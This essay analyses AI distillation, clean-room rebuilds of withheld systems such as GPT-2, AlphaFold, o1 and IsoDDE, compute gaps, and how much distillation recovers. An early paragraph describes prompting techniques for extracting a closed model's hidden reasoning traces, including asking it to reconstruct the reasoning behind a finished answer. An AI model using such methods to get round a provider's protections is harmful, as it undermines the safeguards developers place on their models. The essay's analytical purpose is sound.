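Developers also use model outputs in very different ways. Interconnects describes a developer who uses a GPT model to write examples for a small model that turns PDF files into clean text, runs a huge number of documents through the small model, and trains a third model on the result. The third model is a borderline case of distillation. Strictly it isn't clean, because GPT's outputs helped to make it, but what it gets from GPT is mostly well-transcribed documents, which is very different from copying GPT's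 ability to reason.

To obtain reasoning traces, a rebuilder usually has to get round a protection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, describes several techniques in its *Issue Brief* (2026). A rebuilder can tell the model to write out its reasoning on a hard problem, ask it to criticise and improve a sample of reasoning, or have it explain how it grades an answer. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it down step by step. This produces a plausible reconstruction that may differ from the hidden trace but is still good training material.

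Stealing a model's weights is different from distilling the model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the traffic leaving a data centre for smuggled weights, and notes that distillation needs an entirely different set of defences. A distiller doesn't need to break into the data centre, because the model's answers are already sent out as replies to customers.

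A clean room for an AI model can use another model's published methods but not its outputs. Copyright law is not a good reason for drawing the line there. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) explains that to prove copying, a copyright owner must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. Distillation involves access to the other model's answers, but the distilled model's weights need not resemble the other model's at all. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* similarly notes that distillation does not copy files, source code or weights.

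Distillation lacks a safeguard of the clean-room procedure, in which a monitor removes the original's own material from the specification before the second team sees it. The original model's raw answers go straight into the new model, and they can contain things the owner never meant to share. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that if a model can recite its proprietary training data, any model trained on its outputs is exposed to that data.

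The other reason is that the owner controls access to the outputs. They come from the owner's computers, one request at a time, so the owner can charge for them, limit them or stop supplying them. Nobody can withdraw a published method, or the news that something works. If others can recreate an ability only from outputs, the owner can protect it by keeping the model in-house. That doesn't stop a clean rebuild, so the line roughly marks the limit of the owner's power to withhold an ability.

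### The missing specification

There is a serious objection to talking about clean rooms for AI models at all. It runs as follows:

1. A clean room needs a specification.
2. Sun had published one for Java.
3. No such document exists for a closed model, whose abilities show only in its behaviour.
4. So anyone who wants to study the specification has to collect the model's outputs.
5. Collecting outputs is distillation, so a clean room for a model is impossible.

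How complete the specification must be depends on what the rebuilder wants. Harmony had to match Java in every detail because existing programs relied on those details. A developer who wants a model that repairs software does not need its repairs to look like Claude's, as long as they work.

The claim about Java is true, and so is the claim that closed models lack a specification. Developers discover much of what their own models can do by testing them after training, so they could not provide a full specification even if they wanted to.

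Going on to collect a model's outputs weakens a clean-room claim less than it seems to, because engineers have studied a product's behaviour for a clean room before. *Clones* describes Compaq's engineers doing this with IBM's BIOS.

The last premise is wrong because collecting outputs and training on them are separate acts. One team could use a closed model for a month and write down what it can do, for example that it can find a fault in a 100,000-line program from a user's complaint and repair it without breaking anything else. A monitor could check that the notes contained no transcripts and pass the notes to a second team. The first team would probably be breaching its contract, as a dirty room does when it has agreed not to build a competitor, but none of the closed model's output would reach the new model.

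The second team, however, receives information that is much less useful than Sun's manuals were. A programmer can write `max` from its specification, but a developer who reads that a model can repair large programs learns only what to aim for. I think a clean room for a model is possible, but the objection still holds insofar as the specification provides a goal without a design.

Benchmarks and automatically graded tasks are one way to close the gap. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training makes whatever led to success more likely. If a computer can check the answer, as with a sum or a program that must pass tests, the result can be used directly to train the model, without anyone describing how to do the task. On this view, a large set of graded tasks is a more useful specification than a written description.

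This works for some abilities, but it has limits:

- A set of tasks specifies only what it tests. Harmony had the same problem with the Eclipse tests. Epoch AI warns that developers may optimise distilled models for particular benchmarks, leaving them weaker in general, and a developer who trains only on graded tasks could make the same mistake.
- Many abilities have no automatic check, such as giving tactful advice or writing a persuasive legal memo. Developers often use a model to grade such work against a written list of criteria, and if the grader is a closed model, its outputs are back in the training. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude in this way. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, doubts that it made much difference, because the number of samples was very small.
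- Somebody has to write the tasks. Lambert says that getting the prompts is now often the hardest part, and Anthropic reports that some distillers want Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. A developer could train on its own model's attempts alone and still owe the exercises to a competitor.

So graded tasks can replace a specification where answers can be checked easily and reliably and the tasks don't come from the closed model. Answers in mathematics and programming can largely be checked this way, but general good judgement cannot.

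### A coding skill learned two ways

Suppose a developer wants to train its model to fix software bugs. The developer collects old bug reports from public projects, along with tests that failed before each fix and passed afterwards. The model reads a report and edits the code, and the tests run automatically. Training then makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. This uses no other model's output, so if the model's earlier training was also clean, the result is a clean rebuild.

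The method depends heavily on how good the model already is. If it repairs a given fault once in 50 tries, then 64 tries give a 73 percent chance of at least one success to learn from. If it succeeds once in 10,000 tries, the chance is 0.6 percent and it learns almost nothing from the tests. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Kambhampati similarly says that this kind of training works when the right answer is already among the model's top 15 or so guesses.

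The alternative is to give the same bug reports to Claude, record every file it opens and every change it makes, and train the new model to predict those transcripts piece by piece, a stage developers call supervised fine-tuning. A model that almost never fixes a bug can still learn from the transcripts to reproduce the fault first, look in the right file and run the tests before it stops. Lambert attributes the tendency of some Chinese models to call themselves Claude to this kind of training.

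Developers who use transcripts still need the tests. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that in reinforcement learning the model has to learn from its own attempts, which another model's answers cannot replace. Transcripts therefore give the model a start, and it learns much of the rest by practising against the tests. The published training stages of two open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5, follow this order, with supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning on tasks that include coding or longer jobs using tools. Whether the rebuild was clean depends on who wrote the fine-tuning examples, which a list of stages does not show.

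The two finished models might behave almost identically, so an outsider would need the training records to tell them apart, just as Oracle would have needed a log to know what Google's engineers had read. Developers rarely publish such records. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades developers on disclosure, gave DeepSeek no points for explaining how it acquired its data.

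With these records, the developer could measure how much Claude's transcripts mattered by training twice, with and without them, and comparing how many faults each version repairs. A small difference would mean that nearly all of the skill came from the tests. This comparison adapts Cohen's definition of a clean training method, which is meant to protect a model's users and does not address distillation. Cohen compares training on data that includes a copyrighted work with training on the same data after removing the work and everything derived from it. The method is (κ, β)-clean if every user whose chance of copying the work is at most β when it is removed has a chance of at most κ when it is included.

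Few developers would pay for a second full training run just to find out, though they could afford a smaller version of the experiment. The experiment would not settle a legal dispute either. Cohen quotes legal scholars who objected to an earlier definition of this type, arguing that a copier cannot defend copying by saying that the same material was available elsewhere.

### Compute

Rebuilding Java's library took time and skill but little equipment, and Harmony did it with volunteers and donated code. Training a large model takes a great deal of hardware and electricity, and Artzi notes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that traditional open-source projects never faced such costs in anything like this proportion. Epoch AI calculates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, combined.

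A team with a perfect specification could therefore still be unable to afford the rebuild. Epoch AI points out that even if a developer learned a competitor's method on the day of release, it would need a new training run lasting perhaps three months, while the competitor made further progress.

The shortage also gives developers a reason to leave the clean room. Interconnects describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute, because the closed developer's machines have already done the expensive computation, and says it is far easier to access a banned model than to smuggle in tens of thousands of chips. Google had no comparable reason to look at Sun's implementing code, because its engineers could write their own at reasonable cost, and mostly did.

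### Closed models' text on the public web

Apache could ask its volunteers whether they had read Sun's source code. An AI developer can't say with much confidence whether its model has been trained on another model's output, because models learn from enormous collections of web pages and people have been posting chatbot answers online for years. DeepSeek has said that it trained its base model, V3, only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text. But it also said that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models.

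The effect on DeepSeek's later reasoning model, R1, is hard to judge. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports DeepSeek's statement that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. If that is right, the reinforcement learning itself was clean. But it worked because V3 was already good at guessing, and Science News raises the possibility that some of this ability came from other models' answers in V3's training data.

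Under a strict definition, hardly any model trained on the recent web is a clean rebuild. A developer could use only text from before chatbots became common, but would lose everything written since. It seems more sensible to require that a developer did not seek out a closed model's outputs and made a reasonable effort to filter them out. Harmony's rules were similarly practical in ignoring source files that a volunteer had never opened. The comparison is imperfect because those files could not have influenced the volunteer, whereas a model learns from any closed-model outputs left in its training data.

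### Refusals made for safety

More money or a stricter promise about compatibility might have satisfied Sun. Some AI developers instead say they withhold models because strangers could do harm with them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had made wider access to its Mythos-class models depend on building sufficient safeguards. In testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows. Likewise, only vetted researchers and partners get unrestricted access to OpenAI's cyber-capable models.

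Commercial and safety motives are hard to separate. Terms against building a competing product apply to harmless rivals as much as to dangerous ones, and the companies that warn about distillation would also lose sales to it. But the safety argument can be sound even if the motives are mixed. The Frontier Model Forum is concerned that a distilled model can acquire a skill such as advanced coding with little or none of the original developer's safety training.

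Because of that concern, using a clean room matters less for an AI model than it did for Java. A careful clean room would have answered the charge that Google copied Sun's implementing code. But if a developer independently trains a model that can write attacks on Windows and publishes the weights, the people whose computers it is used against are no safer than if the developer had used outputs from Mythos.

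## Which withheld AI systems have been rebuilt without using their outputs?

Outsiders have rebuilt several withheld AI systems, mostly using published methods and public data. The earliest case here, OpenAI's language model GPT-2, dates from 2019. Later ones include two generations of the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and IsoDDE, a drug-design system that a Google DeepMind spin-off announced in February 2026. The owners disclosed much more about some of these systems than others, so comparing them gives some idea of how much a rebuilder needs to know.

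### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, having trained four sizes of the model, from 124 million to about 1.5 billion weights. At first it released only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the others to write fake news, impersonate people in emails and automate abuse on social media. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the nine-month delay let OpenAI study the risks of each size before releasing the next.

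OpenAI withheld the weights of the large GPT-2 models and most of the training data, but its paper described how the model worked and where the text came from. The text was taken from web pages linked in Reddit posts with enough upvotes. OpenAI had also published the tool that splits text into the fragments GPT-2 takes as input.

Two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling used this information to rebuild the largest version of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they started from the code of Grover, a similar model by other academics, and changed its training objective to match GPT-2's. For the data, they followed the Reddit links themselves, removed Wikipedia because several tests draw on it, and dropped near-duplicates and very short pages. OpenAI had not published its own filters, and the students tried but failed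 to get details from its researchers. The training run would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google donated the computing.

The students reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most of the datasets they tried. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. They published the weights between OpenAI's August and November releases, six to nine months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. The rebuild was also clean, because the students trained on web pages they had gathered and not on the collection of text written by all four GPT-2 models that OpenAI had released in May.

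OpenAI wrote in *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion weights. At that point, nobody had yet published a full-size model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had intended to publish his replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A full-size model therefore stayed unavailable partly because people who could have published one chose not to.

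Solaiman and colleagues accepted that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy for GPT-2, because motivated people could replicate the model anyway. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI explained in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had kept to its schedule to give others a test case of a full staged release. Vanya Cohen, one of the two Brown students, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Cohen had a point, because models of this kind were then the best tools for spotting machine-written text. But OpenAI found little sign of misuse at any stage, so neither the delay nor the rebuild seems to have changed much.

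### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists have spent decades working out these shapes by experiment and collecting them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB). In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted shapes from amino-acid sequences with close to experimental accuracy at CASP14, a round of a contest held every two years. DeepMind outlined the system at the CASP14 conference but did not publish the full method until July 2021.

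David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington did not wait for it. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list what they had learned from the conference:

- AlphaFold 2 started from raw alignments, which set a protein's sequence beside those of its evolutionary relatives, rather than from statistics computed from them.
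- It used attention, a technique that lets a network relate distant parts of the chain directly.
- It passed information back and forth between the sequence and a map of the distances between amino acids.
- It refined the positions of atoms directly, where earlier systems had refined the distance map.
- DeepMind had trained all of this as one network, correcting every part according to errors in the final structure.

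The list gave the ingredients but not how to combine them, so the team tried many arrangements. Its first good version passed information between the sequence and the distance map, as AlphaFold 2 did. The team then added a third track for the positions of atoms in space and let all three exchange information throughout, whereas AlphaFold 2 dealt with these positions only at the end. RoseTTAFold was therefore partly a new design.

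On the CASP14 proteins, RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but clearly better than the next-best automatic systems. Baek and colleagues give limited hardware as one possible reason for the gap with AlphaFold 2. Their graphics cards couldn't hold large proteins during training, so they trained the network on pieces of 260 amino acids. RoseTTAFold still helped solve four experimental datasets that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and it could predict a modest-sized protein's backbone in about ten minutes on one ordinary graphics card.

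The RoseTTAFold paper appeared on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's. Epoch AI counts about seven months from AlphaFold 2's debut to this near-reproduction. According to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, RoseTTAFold's developers trained it on experimental structures from the PDB, so it too was built without AlphaFold 2's outputs.

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's weights, but outsiders couldn't train the system because its training data remained private. Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University set out to build a trainable copy, OpenFold. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenProteinSet* that the alignments they published as training data took more than four million hours of computing.

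AlQuraishi's group used DeepMind's own model for one step of OpenFold's training. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* describes how DeepMind first trained a network on experimental structures and used it to predict the shapes of about 350,000 other proteins. DeepMind then trained a new network from scratch on the confident predictions and the experimental structures together. To copy this faithfully, AlQuraishi's group would have had to train the whole model twice, which they considered prohibitively expensive. They instead used AlphaFold 2's published weights to make predictions for about 270,000 proteins and trained OpenFold once.

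On 90 test cases from the next contest, CASP15, OpenFold averaged 73.8 out of 100 on a standard accuracy score and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6. OpenFold was not a clean rebuild, because its training data included 270,000 AlphaFold 2 predictions. This broke no rule, since AlphaFold 2's weights were public, but rebuilds of its successor later used the same predictions.

### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with one another and with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, May 2024) describes the model and sets out its algorithms in a long supplement. DeepMind later released the code under a licence that ruled out commercial use, and researchers still have to ask DeepMind for the weights.

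DeepMind's is the closest case to Java. Like Sun, DeepMind published a detailed description and controlled who could use its implementation. The supplement was more helpful than Sun's manuals because it explained how each part worked as well as what it had to do. Drug companies had reason to want a version they could use freely, and several teams wrote one.

The start-up Chai Discovery was among the first, announcing its model in *Introducing Chai-1* (2024) on 9 September, four months after the AlphaFold 3 paper. It released the weights and the code for running the model, but not the training code. In November a group at MIT released all of Boltz-1, including the training code, under a licence that allows commercial use. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures*, the work took four months, and cleaning up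 the PDB's inconsistent data was one of the biggest difficulties.

For *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (2025), Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues reproduced AlphaFold 3 from its supplement, then changed the parts they thought they could improve. They trained for 68,000 steps of 128 examples each. DeepMind had trained a similar network for nearly 150,000 steps of 256 examples each, using about four times as much computing. Wohlwend and colleagues attribute some of the saving to their own improvements, but they can't say how much each one contributed because they did not have the budget to test them separately at full size.

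The MIT team compared Boltz-1 with AlphaFold 3 on 541 recent structures and 66 from CASP15. AlphaFold 3 was slightly ahead on overall accuracy, probably because it had more training data on RNA and DNA. On how proteins bind to each other and to small molecules, the differences were within the margin of error. Both models made physical mistakes, such as placing one chain on top of another. Only 43 percent of Boltz-1's top predictions passed every physical check, compared with about 58 percent for AlphaFold 3. The team then added a step that steers predictions away from impossible shapes, which raised Boltz-1's share to 97 percent.

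Other rebuilds took longer. The OpenFold consortium, which includes Novo Nordisk, Bayer and Roche according to *Open source protein models*, began soon after the AlphaFold 3 paper and published a preview in 2025. *OpenFold3-preview* gives the aim as a "bitwise reproduction", a much stricter target than similar accuracy. The preview scored slightly below AlphaFold 3 on single proteins from CASP16, according to Neurosnap's *OpenFold3*. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, built Protenix and improved it over several versions. *Co-Folding AI*, by Apheris, which supplies such models to drug makers, describes Protenix-v1 as the first fully open model to match AlphaFold 3's performance at the same model size and with training data from the same period.

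Comparisons by other researchers suggest that the rebuilt models took longer to match AlphaFold 3 on some tasks than on others. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* reports that AlphaFold 3 had a success rate of 47.9 percent on FoldBench, a set of tests that includes the binding of antibodies to their targets, significantly ahead of Boltz-1 and Chai-1. Even Boltz-2, the MIT group's improved successor to Boltz-1, performed slightly worse than AlphaFold 3, according to *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction*.

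The AlphaFold 3 rebuilds are less independent of DeepMind's models than they appear. For the first 53,000 training steps, Boltz-1's developers drew half their examples from the PDB and half from 270,000 predictions that the OpenFold group had made with AlphaFold 2's weights. Over the whole run, almost two-fifths of Boltz-1's training examples were AlphaFold 2 outputs. DeepMind had also trained AlphaFold 3 partly on predictions from AlphaFold 2 and its multi-protein version, as *Revolutionizing biomolecular structure determination with artificial intelligence* explains.

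Boltz-1 still counts as a clean rebuild of AlphaFold 3, because its developers at MIT used none of AlphaFold 3's outputs or weights. But DeepMind's release of the previous model, AlphaFold 2, saved them a great deal of work. If DeepMind had withheld that model too, they would have had to train or buy a comparable one first.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before answering, and that the model did better when it had more time to think. It did not publish the training method and hid the reasoning traces from users. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, with its weights and a paper on its method.

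Epoch AI lists R1's scores as 79.8 percent on AIME (an American mathematics competition for school pupils), 97.3 percent on MATH (a larger collection of competition problems) and 71.5 percent on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). In DeepSeek's own comparison, o1 scored about the same on the two mathematics tests and about four points higher on GPQA.

With R1, DeepSeek rebuilt a method rather than a particular product. It had no access to o1's training process and didn't need to reproduce it, as long as it found some way to get a model to reason. It had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1, months before o1 came out, and it had V3, a strong base model to train. How clean R1 was remains disputed, because V3's web data contained OpenAI answers and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on OpenAI's outputs.

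Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4×10^24 operations, and offers a "speculative guesstimate" of 4×10^25 for OpenAI's o1. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that the later reasoning training took relatively little computing. On that assumption, most of the tenfold difference lies between the two base models, so the comparison gives almost no information about how much computing DeepSeek needed to copy the reasoning method, or whether it needed less because it already knew reasoning would work. Epoch AI also considers many of the claims about how cheap R1 was overstated.

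DeepSeek published R1 but kept its training data and training code private, so the model was not fully reproducible. Within days, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started the Open-R1 project to recreate the missing parts. One of the project's first steps was to have R1 write solutions to mathematics problems, which it could use to train smaller models. DeepSeek's licence allows this, but Open-R1 was not a clean rebuild because it used R1's outputs. It is better understood as an attempt to work out how an already available model was trained.

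### IsoDDE and OpenDDE

The most recent well-documented case comes from drug discovery. Isomorphic Labs, a company spun off from Google DeepMind, announced IsoDDE on 10 February 2026 in a technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE*. Like AlphaFold 3, IsoDDE predicts structures, but it also estimates how strongly a drug will bind and finds places on a protein where one might attach. *AI can now design drugs in seconds* gives two of the reported scores. On a hard test of unfamiliar drug–protein pairs, IsoDDE succeeded about 50 percent of the time, compared with about 23 percent for AlphaFold 3. On antibodies, it did 2.3 times as well as AlphaFold 3.

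Isomorphic Labs withheld almost everything else. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* describes a 27-page report with few clues to the method, and quotes AlQuraishi: "we know nothing of the details". The company's president, Max Jaderberg, said it had no plans to reveal more, though he hoped the report would "galvanize" other teams. Outsiders also had no API for trying the system, according to *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not*, so they could not have distilled it.

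Five months later a company called Aureka released OpenDDE with its weights and code. Hua, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine*. They built it on the open rebuilds of AlphaFold 3, including Protenix and OpenFold3. Their biggest change was making the central part of the network three times as wide, which roughly tripled its number of weights and multiplied the computation it needed by nine. They also added a stage that models how the molecules' backbones and side chains relate to each other before the network places individual atoms, and a training signal that rewards predictions in which surfaces fit together without gaps or collisions.

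The training used 400 graphics processors for six weeks and then 64 newer ones for another week, about 414,000 processor-hours in total. This excludes five weeks of data preparation on 80 processors. At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, the training would cost about $830,000.

Hua and colleagues measured success by how often the model's top prediction reached at least acceptable quality, meaning a score above 0.23 on DockQ, a scale from 0 to 1 for how well a predicted contact matches the real one. They ran OpenDDE and several open models on 164 recently published antibody complexes:

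| Model | Acceptable or better |
|---|---|
| OpenDDE | 66.4% |
| ESMFold2 | 51.0% |
| Protenix-v1 | 50.0% |
| Boltz-1 | 25.0% |
| OpenFold3 | 21.9% |
| Chai-1 | 16.7% |

OpenDDE reached 70.0 percent on FoldBench's antibody test. When the researchers used the known answers to pick the best of each model's attempts, OpenDDE's score on the recent complexes rose to 80.1 percent. The network often produced the right structure but did not rank it first, so better ranking alone could improve its results.

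Hua and colleagues overstate this result when they describe it as accuracy at IsoDDE's level. IsoDDE still scores higher in their own comparison of antibody results, and they could compare only with its published scores. They also concentrated on how proteins bind to other proteins. They say that OpenDDE is not optimised for predicting how small-molecule drugs attach or how strongly they bind, whereas AlQuraishi had been especially impressed by IsoDDE's ability to handle unfamiliar drug molecules. OpenDDE has therefore rebuilt an important part of IsoDDE, but most of the rest is still to do.

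The model was not trained on IsoDDE's outputs, because none were available, but like Boltz-1 it relied heavily on predictions by other models. In the second of its main training stages, experimental structures made up only 38 percent of the examples. Most of the rest were predicted structures, including entries from DeepMind's public AlphaFold database.

Scientific American's interviewees disagreed about how much IsoDDE owed to private industry data. A scientist at the drug company Takeda raised the question, and Gabriele Corso, one of Boltz's developers, thought that such data was not essential and that plenty of improvement was possible with public data. OpenDDE also supports Corso's view for antibodies, since it came close to IsoDDE using public data, but its results can't show whether the same is true of drug molecules.

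### Does an announcement speed rivals up?

Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2 and o1 as evidence that a breakthrough encourages rivals to try the same thing. The cases can test the stronger claim that an announcement alone is enough. If so, rebuilders who had only an announcement should have finished about as quickly as those who had the full method.

| Withheld system | What the owner had disclosed | Time to a rebuild |
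|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | Method and smaller models | 6 to 9 months |
| AlphaFold 2 | Outline of the method | About 7 months |
| AlphaFold 3 | Detailed method | 4 months (Chai-1), 6 months (Boltz-1) |
| o1 | General type of training | About 4 months |
| IsoDDE | Results and few methods | 5 months, for part of it |

The rebuilds took similar amounts of time, and the teams that knew least were not the slowest. But the teams that knew more generally came closer to the original. The AlphaFold 3 rebuilders had a detailed method and roughly matched the original on most tests. RoseTTAFold's developers had an outline and fell short. OpenDDE's developers had almost nothing from Isomorphic Labs and came close on only some of the original's abilities. R1 doesn't fit this pattern, but DeepSeek had been working on the same kind of training before OpenAI announced o1.

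It is much harder to show that the announcements caused the speed. Nobody knows when these teams would have succeeded without them, and protein modelling was already advancing quickly. ByteDance published a stronger model, Protenix-v2, in April 2026, and ESMFold2 followed in June. Hua and colleagues found that antibody accuracy across these models rises fairly smoothly with the amount of training. If that is right, somebody would probably have trained a bigger model in 2026 even if Isomorphic Labs had not published its report.

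The announcement could still have made the decision easier. Hua and colleagues note that progress in open models had begun to slow and that researchers were asking whether the approach was reaching its limits. A developer might therefore hesitate to spend hundreds of thousands of processor-hours on a larger version of the same design. IsoDDE was evidence that much better results were possible, although it did not show that a larger network was the way to get them. Such evidence mostly affects whether and when a team starts, and helps much less with the work itself.

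The table also contains only successes. Teams that fail to rebuild a system rarely write a paper about it, and a capability that nobody has rebuilt would not appear here. The cases show that some systems can be rebuilt within months, but not how likely that is for the next one.

### Can copied methods make up for a tenfold compute gap?

Epoch AI doubts that copying methods can make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute, mainly because copying works in both directions. Closed developers read academic papers and study open models, and researchers join them as well as leave them. If both sides gain equally from a discovery, the gap between them stays tenfold.

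Knowing the method also doesn't remove most of the expense. Developers use most of their computing for experiments to find out which ideas still work in larger models. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend far more on experiments than on their final training runs, which would be odd if they could copy the results. Some discoveries also help more at larger scale. For example, a developer with ten times the compute of a smaller rival gains more from the transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

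Boltz-1's developers came close to AlphaFold 3 with about a quarter of the compute, which seems to be a counterexample. But a fourfold gap is smaller than a tenfold one, and they had DeepMind's full method and AlphaFold 2's predictions to work with. The protein systems also cost far less to train than leading language models. A university or small company can afford a run like OpenDDE's, but not one like o1's.

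More importantly, Epoch AI is asking whether a developer with little compute can compete at the frontier, which keeps moving, whereas a rebuild has a fixed target. The Brown students could not have kept up with OpenAI after 2019, but they could match GPT-2, and the cost of doing so kept falling. By May 2024, the programmer Andrej Karpathy had written code that could train the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for about $20 (*Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, 2024). Epoch AI's argument is therefore a good reason to expect rebuilders to stay behind the leading developers, but a weaker one to expect any particular capability to stay out of their reach.

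## How much of a closed model can be recreated by training on its outputs?

The students who rebuilt GPT-2 did not use any of its outputs. A developer that distils a closed model gets worked examples from the system it wants to match, which saves much experimenting. The gain can be large, but researchers have measured it mostly on models whose owners allowed the training. It is much harder to estimate how much the Chinese developers accused in 2026 of distilling Claude and the GPT models gained from it.

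### From prompts to a trained student

Developers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. The work has four steps.

1. The developer chooses a skill and writes or collects prompts that call for it. As the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes, a developer can aim at specific skills by choosing what to ask and how often.
2. The developer sends the prompts to the teacher and stores the replies. If a computer can check the answers, the developer can throw out the wrong ones.
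3. The student trains on the stored replies by supervised fine-tuning.
4. The student practises by reinforcement learning and no longer needs the teacher, unless the developer uses the teacher to set or grade the tasks.

The third step has a simple mathematical form. Call the prompt x and the pieces of the teacher's reply y₁ to yₙ. At each point the student gives a probability p to the piece that actually comes next, and training adjusts its weights to lower

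`loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]`

If the student gives a probability of 0.5 to the token the teacher wrote, that token adds 0.69 to the loss, compared with only 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. The student learns to write what the teacher would have written as training reduces this loss over many replies.

Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for training on a closed model's text outputs. In the original technique, the student model learns from the teacher model's probabilities for every possible next piece of text. If the teacher gives "therefore" 70 percent and "so" 20 percent, the student can learn both numbers at once. A customer who receives only text sees only the word the teacher picked, and needs many replies to gather the same information.

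Distillation requires querying the original model, so outsiders can't use it to copy IsoDDE or any language model that a company uses only internally. Epoch AI lists this as a caveat, since leading companies could keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers. Withholding a model protects it less if the company sells something made from it. Anthropic says leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. An outsider could distil one of those, though it would have only some of the withheld model's abilities.

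### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

R1 is a convenient teacher to study because DeepSeek lets others train on R1's outputs, including its reasoning. DeepSeek distilled it into several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI estimates that this required around 4 billion tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. It compares the results on AIME and MATH for mathematics and GPQA for science.

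| Model | Size (active weights) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active weights are the ones a model uses for any one token. R1 has many more in total, but most are inactive at each step.

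The largest student scored about nine-tenths as high as R1. The smallest still did well on MATH, but scored nearly two-thirds lower than R1 on AIME, whose problems are harder. It scored 33.8 percent on GPQA, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four choices. Small models probably struggle with GPQA partly because doing well on it takes a lot of scientific knowledge. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it describes as distilled from larger ones, also do badly on tasks that depend on recalling many facts.

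These final scores don't show how much each student learned from R1, because Qwen2.5 had already learned some mathematics and science in its own training.

### What distillation saves in compute

Epoch AI estimated how much more computing a model trained without distillation would need in its main training run to match a distilled one. On GPQA it would need several times as much, and on MATH hundreds of times as much or more. Epoch AI finds this difference suspicious. A student that gains far more on one test than on another has probably learned a narrow skill rather than the teacher's general ability.

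It therefore looked for cases that cover a wider range of tests:

- Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so six-fold is an upper bound on what distillation contributed.
- OpenAI's mini models plausibly have several times fewer weights than the models they came from, judging by how fast they run. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, although some benchmarks show a wider gap.

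One example measures tokens and the other measures weights, and neither converts neatly into computing power. Epoch AI concludes only that the evidence "weakly" suggests distillation cuts the computing power needed for a broad set of abilities several-fold. It doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold shortage. If the saving were fourfold, for example, a developer with a tenth of a rival's computing power would do as well as if it had two-fifths.

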